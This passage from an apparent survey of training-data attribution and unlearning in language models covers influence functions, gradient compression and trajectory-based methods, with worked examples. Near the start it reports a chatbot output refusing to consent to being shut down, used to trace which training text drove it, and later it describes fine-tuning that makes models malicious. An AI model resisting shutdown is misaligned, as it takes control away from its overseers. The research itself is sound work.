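Developers could still use influence scores to find the examples that belong in a forget set. The scores would have to rank those examples near the top, but wouldn't have to predict the results of retraining exactly.

Grosse and colleagues computed influence scores for models with up to 52 billion parameters. One test output was a chatbot's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top-ranked passages shared little with the refusal except words such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the top-ranked passages included a scene from a novel about a spaceship's computer and a story about a man close to death in a desert. The team could search only a fraction of the training data, so they may have missed passages with more influence.

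They also found that a passage had a significant influence only if the words related to the prompt came before the words related to the answer. A directory that prints 555-0142 before the woman's name would probably score low for a question that gives her name and asks for the number.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, examined whether the passages that influence a factual answer are the ones that state the fact. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 365 million passages of web text and used 5,415 facts as test questions. Their method, TrackStar, compares the gradient of each passage with the gradient of the answer after correcting for curvature. It scales all gradients to the same length because long, irrelevant passages otherwise tend to rank highest.

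They compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, and Gecko, a model that compares texts by meaning. For each fact, they used another language model to check whether any of the ten passages each method ranked highest supported it. They also trained the finished model for one step on each of these passages and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
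|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Keyword search was much better at finding passages that support the fact, but TrackStar's passages affected the model about two and a half times as much. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, one training step on a sentence labelled as stating the fact raised the probability of the answer by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for sentences TrackStar chose.

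Many of the influential passages supported only part of the answer. When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top-ranked passage was about a professor in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. The model may have guessed the city from the name. Other results were irrelevant, such as a podcast about comics for a question about where Cadillac was founded.

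TrackStar ranked fact-stating sentences higher as the models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters, and also as training went on. Chang and colleagues infer that more capable models rely more on text that states the fact. Influence and factual support still did not fully match in the largest model, which produced the figures above.

The one-step test favours TrackStar, because comparing two gradients is close to predicting the effect of one training step. The test also measures how a passage affects a model that has already been trained. A sentence from which the model learned a fact early in training may have no further effect, even though leaving it out of the original training might have mattered a lot. Chang and colleagues suspect a similar effect for the most common facts, for which fewer of the top-ranked passages supported the answer.

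Sindlinger and colleagues avoided this problem by retraining. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and removed the training sentences that had it. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered corpus, then kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The first model presumably got these questions right because of the removed sentences, so a good influence method should rank those sentences near the top.

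Sindlinger and colleagues used versions of GPT-2, a small early language model, trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They ranked each sentence by its influence on a correct test sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself", minus its influence on a nearly identical wrong one, such as "The boy hurt herself". They tried three ways of approximating the curvature. The table shows the best result for each property in the models trained on the most data.

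| Property | Share of the top ten sentences that had it |
|---|---|
| "There are" with a quantity ("There are few cars") | up to 86% |
| Word order in questions; words that need a negation, such as "anymore" | up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns ("himself") | 30% |
| Facts, in a general corpus | up to 35% |
| Facts, in Wikipedia | up to 26% |

Keyword search found reflexives perfectly, roughly matched the best influence method on word order in questions, and did worse on everything else. For Wikipedia facts, 66% of the top ten sentences under one of the methods mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, for example Paris but not France. Only 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." These score high because scaling all gradients to the same length gives a lot of weight to a lone name in a short sentence.

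The results for facts rest on few cases. Filtering lowered accuracy only from 18.8% to 15.1% in the general corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% in Wikipedia, which left 52 and 261 usable facts. The filter removed sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact and most of those that mentioned a less common half alone. The models still knew most of the facts, which suggests that they could infer them from other text or that the filter missed some mentions. Sindlinger and colleagues also trained each model only once, so chance may explain some of the differences between the full and filtered models.

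A high-scoring sentence that lacks the property may still have helped the model learn it. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, ranked the sentences of a Wikipedia corpus by their influence on 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that directly showed it, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5% of the corpus) and retrained. This lowered accuracy on the phenomenon more than removing similar sentences chosen at random did, for all 15 phenomena in each of five small models. The median difference was about 12 percentage points.

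The effect was also specific, since removing the sentences chosen for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on the others by a median of only 0.3 points. In this experiment, influence scores identified text that affected what the models learned but that a filter for the phenomenon itself would have missed.

### Choosing a forget set by influence

The best argument for using influence scores is that they can find unexpected sources, especially when the target is an ability or habit that no keyword describes. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on unwanted traits by fine-tuning models on datasets in which half the examples were bad, for instance because they gave harmful medical advice. Models trained on such data can become malicious in unrelated conversations. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially weakened the trait in every dataset.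 Training on only the highest-scoring 10–20% could make a model more malicious than training on the full dataset.

In these experiments, standard scores for a malicious answer about revenge that contained some legal language favoured training examples about legal terms and tax relief. Kowal and colleagues got better results by scoring influence on a direction representing malice in the model's hidden states, rather than on the wording of one answer.

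Other attempts to change a model by removing influential data have largely failed. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and measured how often the models declined to answer unanswerable questions. They then retrained the models without the 2.5% of examples that supposedly encouraged this behaviour most, or without the 2.5% that supposedly discouraged it most. The effects were unstable and sometimes went in the wrong direction.

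The same thing happened with refusals of harmful requests. On one safety test, the 7-billion-parameter model originally scored 0.841. Removing the examples that supposedly encouraged refusal lowered its score to 0.825, and so did removing those that supposedly discouraged it. Removing random examples lowered the score further, to 0.806.

Deleting the examples that supposedly encouraged refusal did little, but the scores were still useful for identifying examples where changing the content would have a large effect. When Luo and colleagues kept those examples but rewrote the responses to teach the opposite behaviour, the safety score fell to 0.416. It fell only to 0.631 when they rewrote randomly chosen examples in the same way.

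Rosser and Lee described similar failures in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026). They removed fine-tuning examples that showed habits such as bold formatting or telling users that their feelings are valid, but most of the habits barely changed after retraining.

These results may differ because the behaviours came from different numbers of examples. In the datasets of Kowal and colleagues, the malice came mainly from a known half of the fine-tuning examples, and filtering could remove many of them. A model can learn to refuse requests or use bold text from many examples, including some in its pretraining data, which these experiments did not change. Deleting a small share of those examples then has little effect.

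For the phone number itself, a text search is the better place to start, since the developer most needs to find the pages that print it. Influence scores could then help find pages that the search missed, such as one that spells the number out in words. But a high score alone does not justify adding a page to the forget set. Pages about other people with the woman's first name might also score high, and unlearning them could damage harmless knowledge. A low score is not a good reason to leave a page out either, since an exact copy of the staff page may score low only because the model has already learned the number from the original.

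## What it costs to estimate influence over a whole corpus

An influence estimate costs far less when the developer already knows which pages to remove than when the developer still has to find them. Suppose the forget set F contains the four web pages with the woman's phone number. The influence formula is linear, so the estimated effects of removing the pages add up:

θ₋F − θ* ≈ (1/N) H⁻¹ Σ ∇ℓ(z; θ*), summed over the pages z in F

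The developer computes four gradients, adds them and multiplies the sum by H⁻¹. This requires only one inverse-Hessian product, however many pages F contains.

To find the pages, the developer has to score every page in the corpus by its influence on an output f, here the log-probability of the woman's number. Each score is the product of ∇f, H⁻¹ and the page's own gradient, and Grosse and colleagues explain that the order of multiplication matters. Multiplying H⁻¹ by ∇f first takes one inverse-Hessian product per query (one output to trace). Each page then needs only a dot product with its gradient, but computing gradients for a whole corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining the model.

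### The size of the numbers

The largest model that Chang and colleagues studied has 8 billion weights and was trained on 160 billion tokens. Its Hessian has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, which would take up 128 exabytes (128 million terabytes) at two bytes per entry.

A single gradient has 8 billion entries and takes up 16 GB. Cutting the corpus into sequences of 1,024 tokens gives about 156 million sequences, and storing a gradient for each would take about 2.5 exabytes.

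Some of this storage can be avoided without losing accuracy. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum over tokens, and each token contributes the product of two vectors: the input to the matrix and the gradient at its output. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) stores these vectors instead of the full gradient wherever that saves work, and computes dot products directly from them. For a matrix with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, storing the vectors for a 1,024-token sequence takes 21 million numbers instead of 67 million. Even if the saving were as large for every matrix, the corpus would still need about 0.8 exabytes, so larger savings require approximation.

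### Computing an inverse-Hessian product

The older approach is an iterative algorithm called LiSSA, which never builds the matrix. It relies on the fact that software can multiply the curvature matrix by a vector at roughly the cost of a gradient. With the damped matrix G + λI in place of H, and a starting vector v, each step computes

rⱼ = v + (I − α(G + λI)) rⱼ₋₁, starting from r₀ = v

For a small enough constant α, the vector αrⱼ approaches (G + λI)⁻¹v as j increases. For example, suppose a model has one weight, with G + λ = 2, v = 1 and α = ¼. Then r takes the values 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2, so αr approaches ½, which equals (G + λ)⁻¹v.

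In practice, each LiSSA step uses a small batch of training examples, and an accurate answer often takes thousands of steps. This is feasible for a known forget set, since a few thousand steps are far fewer than 156 million gradients, but LiSSA has to start again for every query.

Grosse and colleagues replaced it with EK-FAC, a method that approximates the curvature once and reuses the result. EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers. Within a layer, it approximates the curvature of each weight matrix using two smaller matrices, one describing how the inputs vary together and the other how the gradients at the outputs vary together. For the matrix with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, the full curvature has 4.5 × 10¹⁵ entries, while the two small matrices have 285 million in total. The approximation can be inverted by inverting the two small matrices separately and combining the results.

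This shortcut assumes that the inputs and the output gradients are statistically independent. To reduce the error, EK-FAC measures the curvature again along each direction that the small matrices identify. In total, it stores about five numbers per weight in this matrix.

On a language model with 810 million parameters, EK-FAC agreed with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did, and both did better than a dot product of gradients, which ignores curvature. In smaller networks, EK-FAC was also orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA when there were several queries to answer. The team applied EK-FAC only to the feed-forward blocks, so the estimates miss any influence that passes through the attention weights.

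### Searching without computing every gradient for every query

EK-FAC did not reduce the computation needed for the training gradients. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce it in 2023. One was to choose the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query and compute gradients only for those. This takes little computation, but it misses influential text with different wording, which a developer couldn't find with a keyword search either.

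The other method was to process many queries together. A training gradient does not depend on the query, so it can be computed once and used for dozens of queries if the query gradients fit in memory. To save memory, the team multiplied each query gradient by the inverse curvature and compressed the result into a rank-32 matrix, which can be described by 32 pairs of vectors, with negligible error. This let them apply influence functions to a model with 52 billion parameters and at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens. But a new batch of queries would have required computing all the training gradients again.

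A developer who expects many queries can instead compute each training gradient once and store a compressed copy. The usual compression method is random projection. If a layer's gradient is a matrix, the software multiplies it on both sides by fixed random matrices, which shrinks it but roughly preserves dot products. TrackStar reduces the 8-billion-parameter model's gradient to 65,536 numbers. Its index of all 365 million training passages takes 87 TB and can be used for any later query. At the same rate, an index of Dolma, the three-trillion-token corpus behind OLMo-7B, would take about 1,600 TB.

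Using fewer numbers to represent each passage reduces accuracy. Chang and colleagues found that results for their largest model were still improving at 65,536 numbers per passage, but they did not have enough memory to use more.

### Low-rank storage

*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses the projected gradients further by approximating each projected matrix as the product of two vectors. A 32 × 32 matrix, for example, is stored as 64 numbers instead of 1,024. LoRIF also keeps only the strongest directions of the curvature matrix. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which traces the loss of a model's safety training back to particular data, uses the same two-vector format and also stores 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024.

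Both steps lose information, but the saved space allows a larger projection, which improves accuracy more than the compression reduces it. To measure accuracy, Li and colleagues used the linear datamodelling score. They trained many models on random subsets of the data, predicted each model's outputs by adding up the influence scores of the examples in its subset, and computed the rank correlation between predictions and results. A perfect ranking scores 1. The table gives results for GPT-2 small, with LoGRA, an earlier projection method, for comparison. (A GiB is about 1.07 GB.)

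| Method | Score | Storage | Time for 487 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.39 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoGRA, large index | 0.31 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| LoRIF, large index | 0.34 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| LoGRA, medium index | 0.21 | 144 GiB | 56 seconds |
| LoRIF, small index | 0.21 | 17 GiB | 26 seconds |

EK-FAC is the most accurate method here because it uses full gradients, but it is also the slowest because it recomputes them. The times exclude building an index, which still requires computing one gradient per training example.

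Retraining large models on many subsets takes too much compute, so the team tested them with the one-step training test from the TrackStar experiments. On a 7-billion-parameter model, LoRIF came close to LoGRA's result with a twentieth of the storage. With about 40% of LoGRA's storage, it raised the answer's probability by 0.99%, compared with 0.55% for LoGRA. The largest test used a 70-billion-parameter model and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, and LoRIF again did better than LoGRA with less storage. In principle, the same format could shrink TrackStar's 87 TB index to about 3 TB, but Li and colleagues have not tested it on a full pretraining corpus.

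### Replacing the gradients

Two methods from June 2026 avoid computing a gradient for every candidate. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) resembles pooled blood testing, where a laboratory mixes samples from many people and works out from the positive pools who is ill. It assigns every training example to several random, overlapping subsets. For each subset, it trains a small add-on that shifts the unchanged model's output scores roughly as training on that subset would. To answer a query, it applies the add-ons one at a time, records how much each changes the loss, and solves for a small set of examples that would explain all the changes.

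STRIDE needed 9.9 hours and 8.4 GB of GPU memory for a 1.38-billion-parameter model trained on 18.2 billion tokens. The team estimated that LoGRA would take 52 hours. STRIDE's linear datamodelling score was 0.17 and LoGRA's was 0.11, both of which are low. A standard model for comparing texts by meaning, which uses nothing from the trained model, scored 0.13 in three hours.

The method also depends on influence being concentrated in a few examples. Dagli and colleagues illustrate their calculation with about 50 influential examples among 11.4 million, and report that influence was concentrated in the datasets they checked. But Grosse and colleagues found that in a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for only 12% to 52% of the positive influence, depending on the query. In a corpus of 11.4 million examples, the top 1% would be 114,000. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge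 that their measure may understate the concentration, but a fact that appears on hundreds of pages still seems hard to trace this way.

Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026), in *Influcoder*, train a small text encoder to estimate how similar two texts' gradients are. They first compute gradients for a sample of texts and measure the similarity of each pair of gradients. The encoder then learns to represent each text as a vector of only 512 numbers, so that texts with similar gradients get similar vectors. Scoring a new text takes one pass through the encoder, which has 68 million parameters.

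For a target model with 4 billion parameters, the encoder was 35 times as fast as LoGRA. It was 18 times as fast as LoGRA on a smaller substitute model, but it had to be trained first, so it saved time overall only after about 25,000 texts. In a test with 66 toxic examples hidden among 10,000, the encoder ranked them almost as well as LESS, an established gradient method (0.65 compared with 0.66, where 1 is perfect). It took about six minutes including setup, while LESS took 80.

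Those collections are small, and Kachler and colleagues report that accuracy drops considerably on kinds of text that the encoder did not see in training. This is a serious drawback for searching the web pages used to train a language model. The method also leaves out the inverse Hessian, so even a perfect encoder would reproduce only gradient similarity.

### How much accuracy the shortcuts lose

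*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text and checked their predictions against 400 retrained models. TrackStar had a linear datamodelling score of 0.18 and EK-FAC 0.26. SOURCE, which uses a few saved checkpoints from training, scored 0.39. MAGIC, which works backwards through the whole training run, scored 0.98.

EK-FAC did not compress its gradients and scored only slightly higher than TrackStar, so compression explains little of the error in this test. Most of the gap appears to come from using only the finished model. The scores don't hold across papers, though. EK-FAC reached 0.39 in the LoRIF experiments, which used a different training set-up.

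MAGIC requires rerunning the training and saving intermediate states, so outsiders can use it only for fine-tuning they do themselves. Quirke and colleagues applied it to a 7-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned on 130 million tokens, mostly biology texts from the WMDP benchmark's forget set. They deleted the 10% of tokens with the most influence on a test of hazardous biology knowledge and retrained the model. The loss on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 after deleting random tokens.

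### The scale reached by late 2026

Large models and large corpora have so far appeared in separate experiments.

| Work | Parameters | Data searched |
|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues (2023) | 52 billion | about 10 million pretraining sequences |
| Chang and colleagues (2024) | 8 billion | the whole corpus of 365 million passages |
| Li and colleagues (January 2026) | 70 billion | 3.8 million fine-tuning examples |
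| Dagli and colleagues (June 2026) | 1.38 billion | 18.2 billion tokens of pretraining text |
| Liu and colleagues (dattri-LLM, September 2026) | 110 billion | 512 sequences |

The 110-billion-parameter result is a speed test on four GPUs, which shows that the calculation fits in memory. Retraining tests of accuracy covered models with up to 7 billion parameters. None of these projects searched the full pretraining corpus of a model with tens of billions of parameters.

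### Using the estimate to change the weights

A developer with a known forget set can skip the search and add the estimated effect of removal directly to the weights. Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, extended this idea from deleting examples to correcting them. Suppose the developer wants to keep the staff page but replace the woman's number with random digits. If z is the original page and z̃ the corrected one, the influence formula gives

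θ_new ≈ θ* + (1/N) H⁻¹ [∇ℓ(z; θ*) − ∇ℓ(z̃; θ*)]

The update undoes the effect of the original page and adds the effect of the corrected one. Anything that contributes equally to both gradients cancels out, so the rest of the page should keep most of its influence. In a language model, each token is both a prediction target and context for later tokens, and the correction has to change it in both roles. Warnecke and colleagues used this approach to remove memorised text from a language model.

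They also developed an update that uses only gradients, needs less computation, and was several orders of magnitude faster than retraining. For simple models such as logistic regression, whose loss has a single minimum, they proved a limit on how much the result differs from retraining if the developer adds noise during training. They could not prove this for neural networks.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation*, avoid the Hessian by a different argument, presented for classifiers. By the influence formula, deleting an example has the same effect as adding one with the opposite gradient. The model could learn that added example by ordinary gradient descent, which amounts to gradient ascent on the deleted example. This takes little compute, but it drops H⁻¹, which limits movement in directions where the training loss curves steeply.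 Suppose a model has two weights, the training loss curves 100 times as steeply along the first as along the second, and the forget example has a gradient of 1 along each. The influence update moves the second weight 100 times as far as the first, whereas gradient ascent moves both equally. For the same estimated rise in the loss on the forget example, gradient ascent raises the loss on the training data about 25 times as much.

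The 2025 paper calls the resulting damage "over-forgetting", and its method corrects the update with gradients from the remaining data. The method also limits the size of gradients during the original training, which a developer can't do for a model that is already trained. With the correction, it resembles the usual combination of gradient ascent and a retain term.

The 2024 survey *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* named the amount of computation required as one of two obstacles to influence-based unlearning. This is now less of a problem, since EK-FAC can compute the necessary product for models with tens of billions of parameters. But most of the later reductions in computation help only with the search for influential pages. A projected gradient or an encoder's vector is enough to rank a page, but it does not contain the 8 billion separate changes needed to update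 an 8-billion-parameter model.

The other obstacle, approximation error, remains, as EK-FAC's score of 0.26 in the GPT-2 comparison suggests. Recent work has also focused on uses other than updating weights. The dattri-LLM paper lists debugging, data selection and data valuation as applications, and Quirke and colleagues used their scores to filter the training data and then retrained. Influence-based weight updates therefore still seem uncommon for large language models.

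## Why one example's effect cannot be subtracted after training

A developer who logged every update during training could not remove the effect of the staff page with the woman's phone number by subtracting that page's update from the finished weights. The subtraction would take almost no computation, but the result would be wrong because all the later updates would have been different without the page.

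Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, list four obstacles to removing an example from a trained model:

- Developers know little about how each example affects the weights. Influence functions require a lot of computation, and it was not clear how to apply them to the weights of a deep network.
- Training is random. The program draws batches at random, changes their order on each pass through the data, and often runs parallel computations that finish in an unpredictable order.
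- Training is incremental. Each update starts from weights that reflect all the earlier updates, so an example affects every update after it.
- Many different sets of weights fit the data about equally well, and chance helps decide which of them training reaches.

Attribution methods have since improved the estimates of each example's effect, and a developer can record the random choices. The harder problem is that training is incremental, so each update depends on the ones before it.

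### What counts as unlearning when training is random

Training twice on the same data usually produces different models, so an unlearned model has no single retrained model to match. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore compare distributions of models, as Xu and colleagues also do in their standard for exact unlearning.

Under this definition, proof that a model has unlearned a page has to come from the procedure that produced the model. Inspecting the weights cannot prove it, because training runs on the same data can produce different weights, and a given set of weights can result from more than one dataset.

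Suppose a company trains a model without the staff page and then trains it further on that page. If the company saved a copy of the model before adding the page, it can restore that copy. Otherwise, Bourtoule and colleagues consider it most convincing to retrain from scratch without the page. The retrained model will probably differ from the unsaved version, but it is just as valid, since neither was trained on the page.

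They reject differential privacy as a substitute. It limits how much any single example can change the model, but the limit has to be above zero or the model would learn nothing, so some effect of the page could remain.

### Two training steps by hand

A model with one weight and two training examples shows why the logged update is the wrong amount to subtract. The weight θ starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and the loss on an example x is ½(θ − x)². The gradient is θ − x, so each step moves the weight halfway towards the example.

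Suppose the model trains on 4 and then on 2. The first step moves the weight from 0 to 2, and the second leaves it there because the weight already equals the example. Training on 2 alone would have moved the weight from 0 to 1, so the 4 raised the final weight by 1. But the logged update for the 4 is 2, and subtracting that gives a weight of 0 instead of 1.

The log is misleading because training on the 4 also changed the next step. Without the 4, the step on the 2 would have raised the weight by 1, but after the 4 it left the weight unchanged.

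In the reverse order, the weight moves from 0 to 1 and then to 2.5. The effect of the 4 is now 1.5, which equals the logged update because no step followed it.

| Order | Final weight | Final weight without the 4 | Effect of the 4 | Logged update for the 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, then 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2, then 4 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Both models saw the same two examples once each, yet subtracting 1 is right for one model and wrong for the other.

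### From two steps to a whole training run

In the example, the step on 2 halved the effect of the 4. In general, a training step multiplies any existing difference between two versions of a weight by about 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the second derivative of the loss at that step. Here the factor is 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If ten examples had followed the 4, its effect would have shrunk to 2 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.002.

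For a model with many weights, the Hessian takes the place of h. Suppose the example z appears once, at step k, in a batch of B examples, and T is the last step. The effect of leaving z out is then approximately

θ₋z − θ* ≈ (η_k/B) (I − η_T H_T) ⋯ (I − η_{k+1} H_{k+1}) ∇ℓ(z; θ_k)

Here θ_k is the set of weights just before step k, and H_t is the Hessian of the loss on the batch at step t. For the 4 in the first order, this gives 0.5 × 0.5 × (−4) = −1, so leaving out the 4 lowers the final weight by 1. If z appears several times, each appearance adds a term.

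The formula is exact in the worked example because the curvature never changes. In a language model, leaving out z also changes the Hessians at later training steps, and the formula does not include that change.

Later training quickly erases the effect of z in directions where the loss curves steeply upwards, as long as the learning rate is not too large. The effect lasts where the loss is almost flat, because the factor is close to 1, and grows where the loss curves downwards, because the factor is above 1. The effect of the staff page therefore depends on everything the model trained on afterwards. Influence functions do not account for this because they use only the finished weights.

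### Following the training run

To apply the formula step by step, a developer needs the weights from every step after the page appeared. For an 8-billion-parameter model, saving a 16 GB copy after each of 100,000 steps would take 1.6 million GB of storage. Trajectory-based attribution methods, which follow the training run instead of using only the final weights, have to reduce this storage.

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces SOURCE, a method that divides the training run into segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. For a segment of K steps with average learning rate η and average Hessian H, the long product becomes a single factor, exp(−ηKH). If ηK is 10, a page seen before the segment keeps about 90% of its effect in a direction with curvature 0.01 and almost none in a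 direction with curvature 1.

SOURCE used six checkpoints in the reported experiments, so it took about six times as much computation as an influence function with the same curvature approximation. If one segment covers the whole run, SOURCE roughly equals a damped influence function with λ = 1/(ηK). Using several segments lets it separate pretraining from fine-tuning. An influence function computed on both datasets assumes that the finished weights are the best fit to both, which is unlikely if fine-tuning has made the model forget some of its pretraining.

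*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) aims for an exact derivative. It fixes every random choice, so the finished model depends only on the training data. Each example gets a weight of 1 in the loss, and the software works backwards through the training run to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect a chosen output. It keeps only a few saved states in memory at a time and recomputes the others when needed.

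Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing a random 1% of the training data and retraining with the same random choices. The correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for a fine-tuned language model with 2 billion parameters. Earlier methods reached about 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than chance on the language model. MAGIC became less accurate when they removed more of the data, up to 20%, because it also extrapolates linearly from the original run.

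MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, for each output the developer wants to trace. That is worthwhile for ranking every training example at once. But a developer who already knows which pages to remove can get an exact result by retraining once without them.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed to trace many outputs. One backward pass can trace a weighted combination of outputs, so the method estimates the scores for all the outputs from a smaller number of combinations. The paper tests this on language models with up to 92 million parameters. The method also uses a forward pass, which calculates how the finished weights would respond to a chosen change in the training data. This is the information required for an unlearning update, but the forward pass has to go through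 the whole training run again.

#### Where these methods break down

MAGIC's best results come from fairly short runs. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied it to small language models trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. For a model with 86 million parameters, the gradient that MAGIC passes backwards grew by 0.4–0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, growth of 0.4% multiplies a number by about 10⁵³, but standard 32-bit numbers only go up to about 3 × 10³⁸. As a result, 44.7% of the scores overflowed.

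Capping the gradient's size prevented the overflow, but the scores then barely predicted the results of retraining, with linear datamodelling scores of 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs. MAGIC scored between 0.86 and 0.99 over windows of 100 steps on a model with 152 million parameters. A developer can therefore measure a page's effect over the next hundred steps much more reliably than the effect that remains at the end of training.

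Even the accurate scores applied only to the run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or optimiser, the new ranking of the same pieces of text had a correlation of at most 0.09 with the old one. Patterns for whole types of text were more stable. For example, worked arithmetic examples were overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful pieces in every run they compared. In a separate test, the model solved none of 200 test problems when all the worked examples were deleted from further training, and 148 when random pieces were deleted instead.

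Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, investigated the errors of a related family of methods that apply the product formula directly. They found three sources:

- The formula often describes a different optimiser from the one that trained the model.
- It replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- Rounding and unpredictable hardware timing add small errors, which also affect retraining.

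The product formula assumes plain gradient descent, but most language models train with AdamW. AdamW sets the size of each step using running averages of the gradient and its square, so one example also affects the sizes of later steps. Deng and colleagues derived a version of the formula for AdamW and tested it by leaving one example out of one update and completing the run. For GPT-2, their version raised the correlation between predicted and true effects from 0.48 to 0.84 at the lowest learning rate they tried.

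Results for Llama 3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, depended heavily on the learning rate. At the lowest rate, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.67. At a rate 12 times as high, it rose only from 0.16 to 0.28, although the run had just 64 steps. Larger steps increase the straight-line error, which accumulates over later steps.

The calculation also has to be compressed, because it tracks how a change in each weight would spread to every other weight and to AdamW's running averages. For a model with a billion weights, this takes a matrix of 3 × 10¹⁸ entries. Deng and colleagues follow only a small random selection of the weights at a time and average the results of ten selections. This approximation may account for some of the remaining error.

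### Unlearning without the training history

Developers can avoid calculating an example's effect by applying gradient ascent to the finished model. In the two-step example, one ascent step at the same learning rate moves the weight away from 4 by half its current distance. The model trained on 4 and then 2 goes from 2 to 1, which happens to be the retrained weight. The model trained in the reverse order goes from 2.5 to 1.75. A second step takes the models to −0.5 and about 0.63, so the second model passes the correct weight without landing on it.

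The gap between the two models starts at 0.5 and grows by half with each step, to 0.75 and then 1.125. After ten steps it would be about 29. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that the same thing happens in a larger class of models.

#### The theorem

Their proof concerns linear regression with more weights than examples. One model trains on dataset A and then on dataset B, and another trains on B and then on A. Each stage minimises

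‖Xθ − y‖² + μ‖θ − θ_prev‖²

Here X holds the inputs, y the correct answers and θ_prev the weights from the previous stage. The second term, which makes this a form of ridge regression, keeps the new weights close to θ_prev, so the order of the stages affects the final weights.

Both models then go through gradient ascent on the same k forget examples, whose inputs are X_U. If their weights differ by Δ₀ before unlearning, then after t steps they differ by

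Δ_t = (I + (2η/k) X_UᵀX_U)ᵗ Δ₀

Each step enlarges the part of the difference that affects predictions on the forget examples and leaves the rest unchanged. Yu and colleagues prove that this part is not zero. Once the number of steps t is large enough, the average squared difference between the two models' predictions on a general test set is at least a constant times (1 + ρ)²ᵗ, where ρ is positive. The predictions therefore move apart exponentially, and eventually at most one of the two models can still be close to the retrained model.

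The two unlearned models should have different targets, since retraining on A then B gives a different result from retraining on B then A. But these targets are a fixed distance apart, while the distance between the unlearned models keeps growing, so at least one unlearned model must eventually be far from its own target. This may take more steps, and long runs of gradient ascent ruin language models anyway, so the practical question is whether models also diverge during short runs.

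#### Four orderings of the same training

Yu and colleagues tested this on five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model in four stages, on general instructions, TOFU's invented authors, school mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. They made four versions of each model, placing the refusals first, second, third or last and keeping the other stages in the same order. Then they used gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO to make the models unlearn the refusals.

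The table shows how much the average log-probability of refusals, including 20 rewordings, fell after one pass of gradient ascent. A higher number means more forgetting. Unlearning used a lower learning rate for the Qwen model, so the numbers can be compared only within a column.

| Position of the refusal stage | Llama 3.2-1B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.89 | 14.85 | 0.12 |
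| Second | 5.34 | 7.20 | 1.37 |
| Third | 6.35 | 8.22 | 2.70 |
| Last | 0.18 | 2.92 | −0.86 |

In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and unlearning method, forgetting was weakest when the model had learned the refusals last. Yu and colleagues call this the recency effect. In the Qwen model, refusals even became more likely on average. The product formula suggests that the recency effect may occur because no later stage had weakened what the model learned from the refusals.

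But the models' initial behaviour does not fully explain the differences. For each of the two Llama models in the table, two versions gave almost identical predictions before unlearning, on both the refusals and the retained material, but still diverged once unlearning began. A developer could not have predicted from testing the finished model how it would respond to unlearning.

This result does not necessarily contradict the finding that image-and-text models lose fine-tuned knowledge faster than knowledge from pretraining, because the two experiments make different comparisons. Yu and colleagues varied the position of a single dataset within fine-tuning, which avoids the differences in frequency between famous faces and invented ones.

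The side effects also depended on the training order. The change in accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, differed by more than 20% between versions of the same model. After unlearning with gradient ascent, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy fell by 22.5% if it had been trained on the refusals third and rose by 5.9% if it had been trained on them first.

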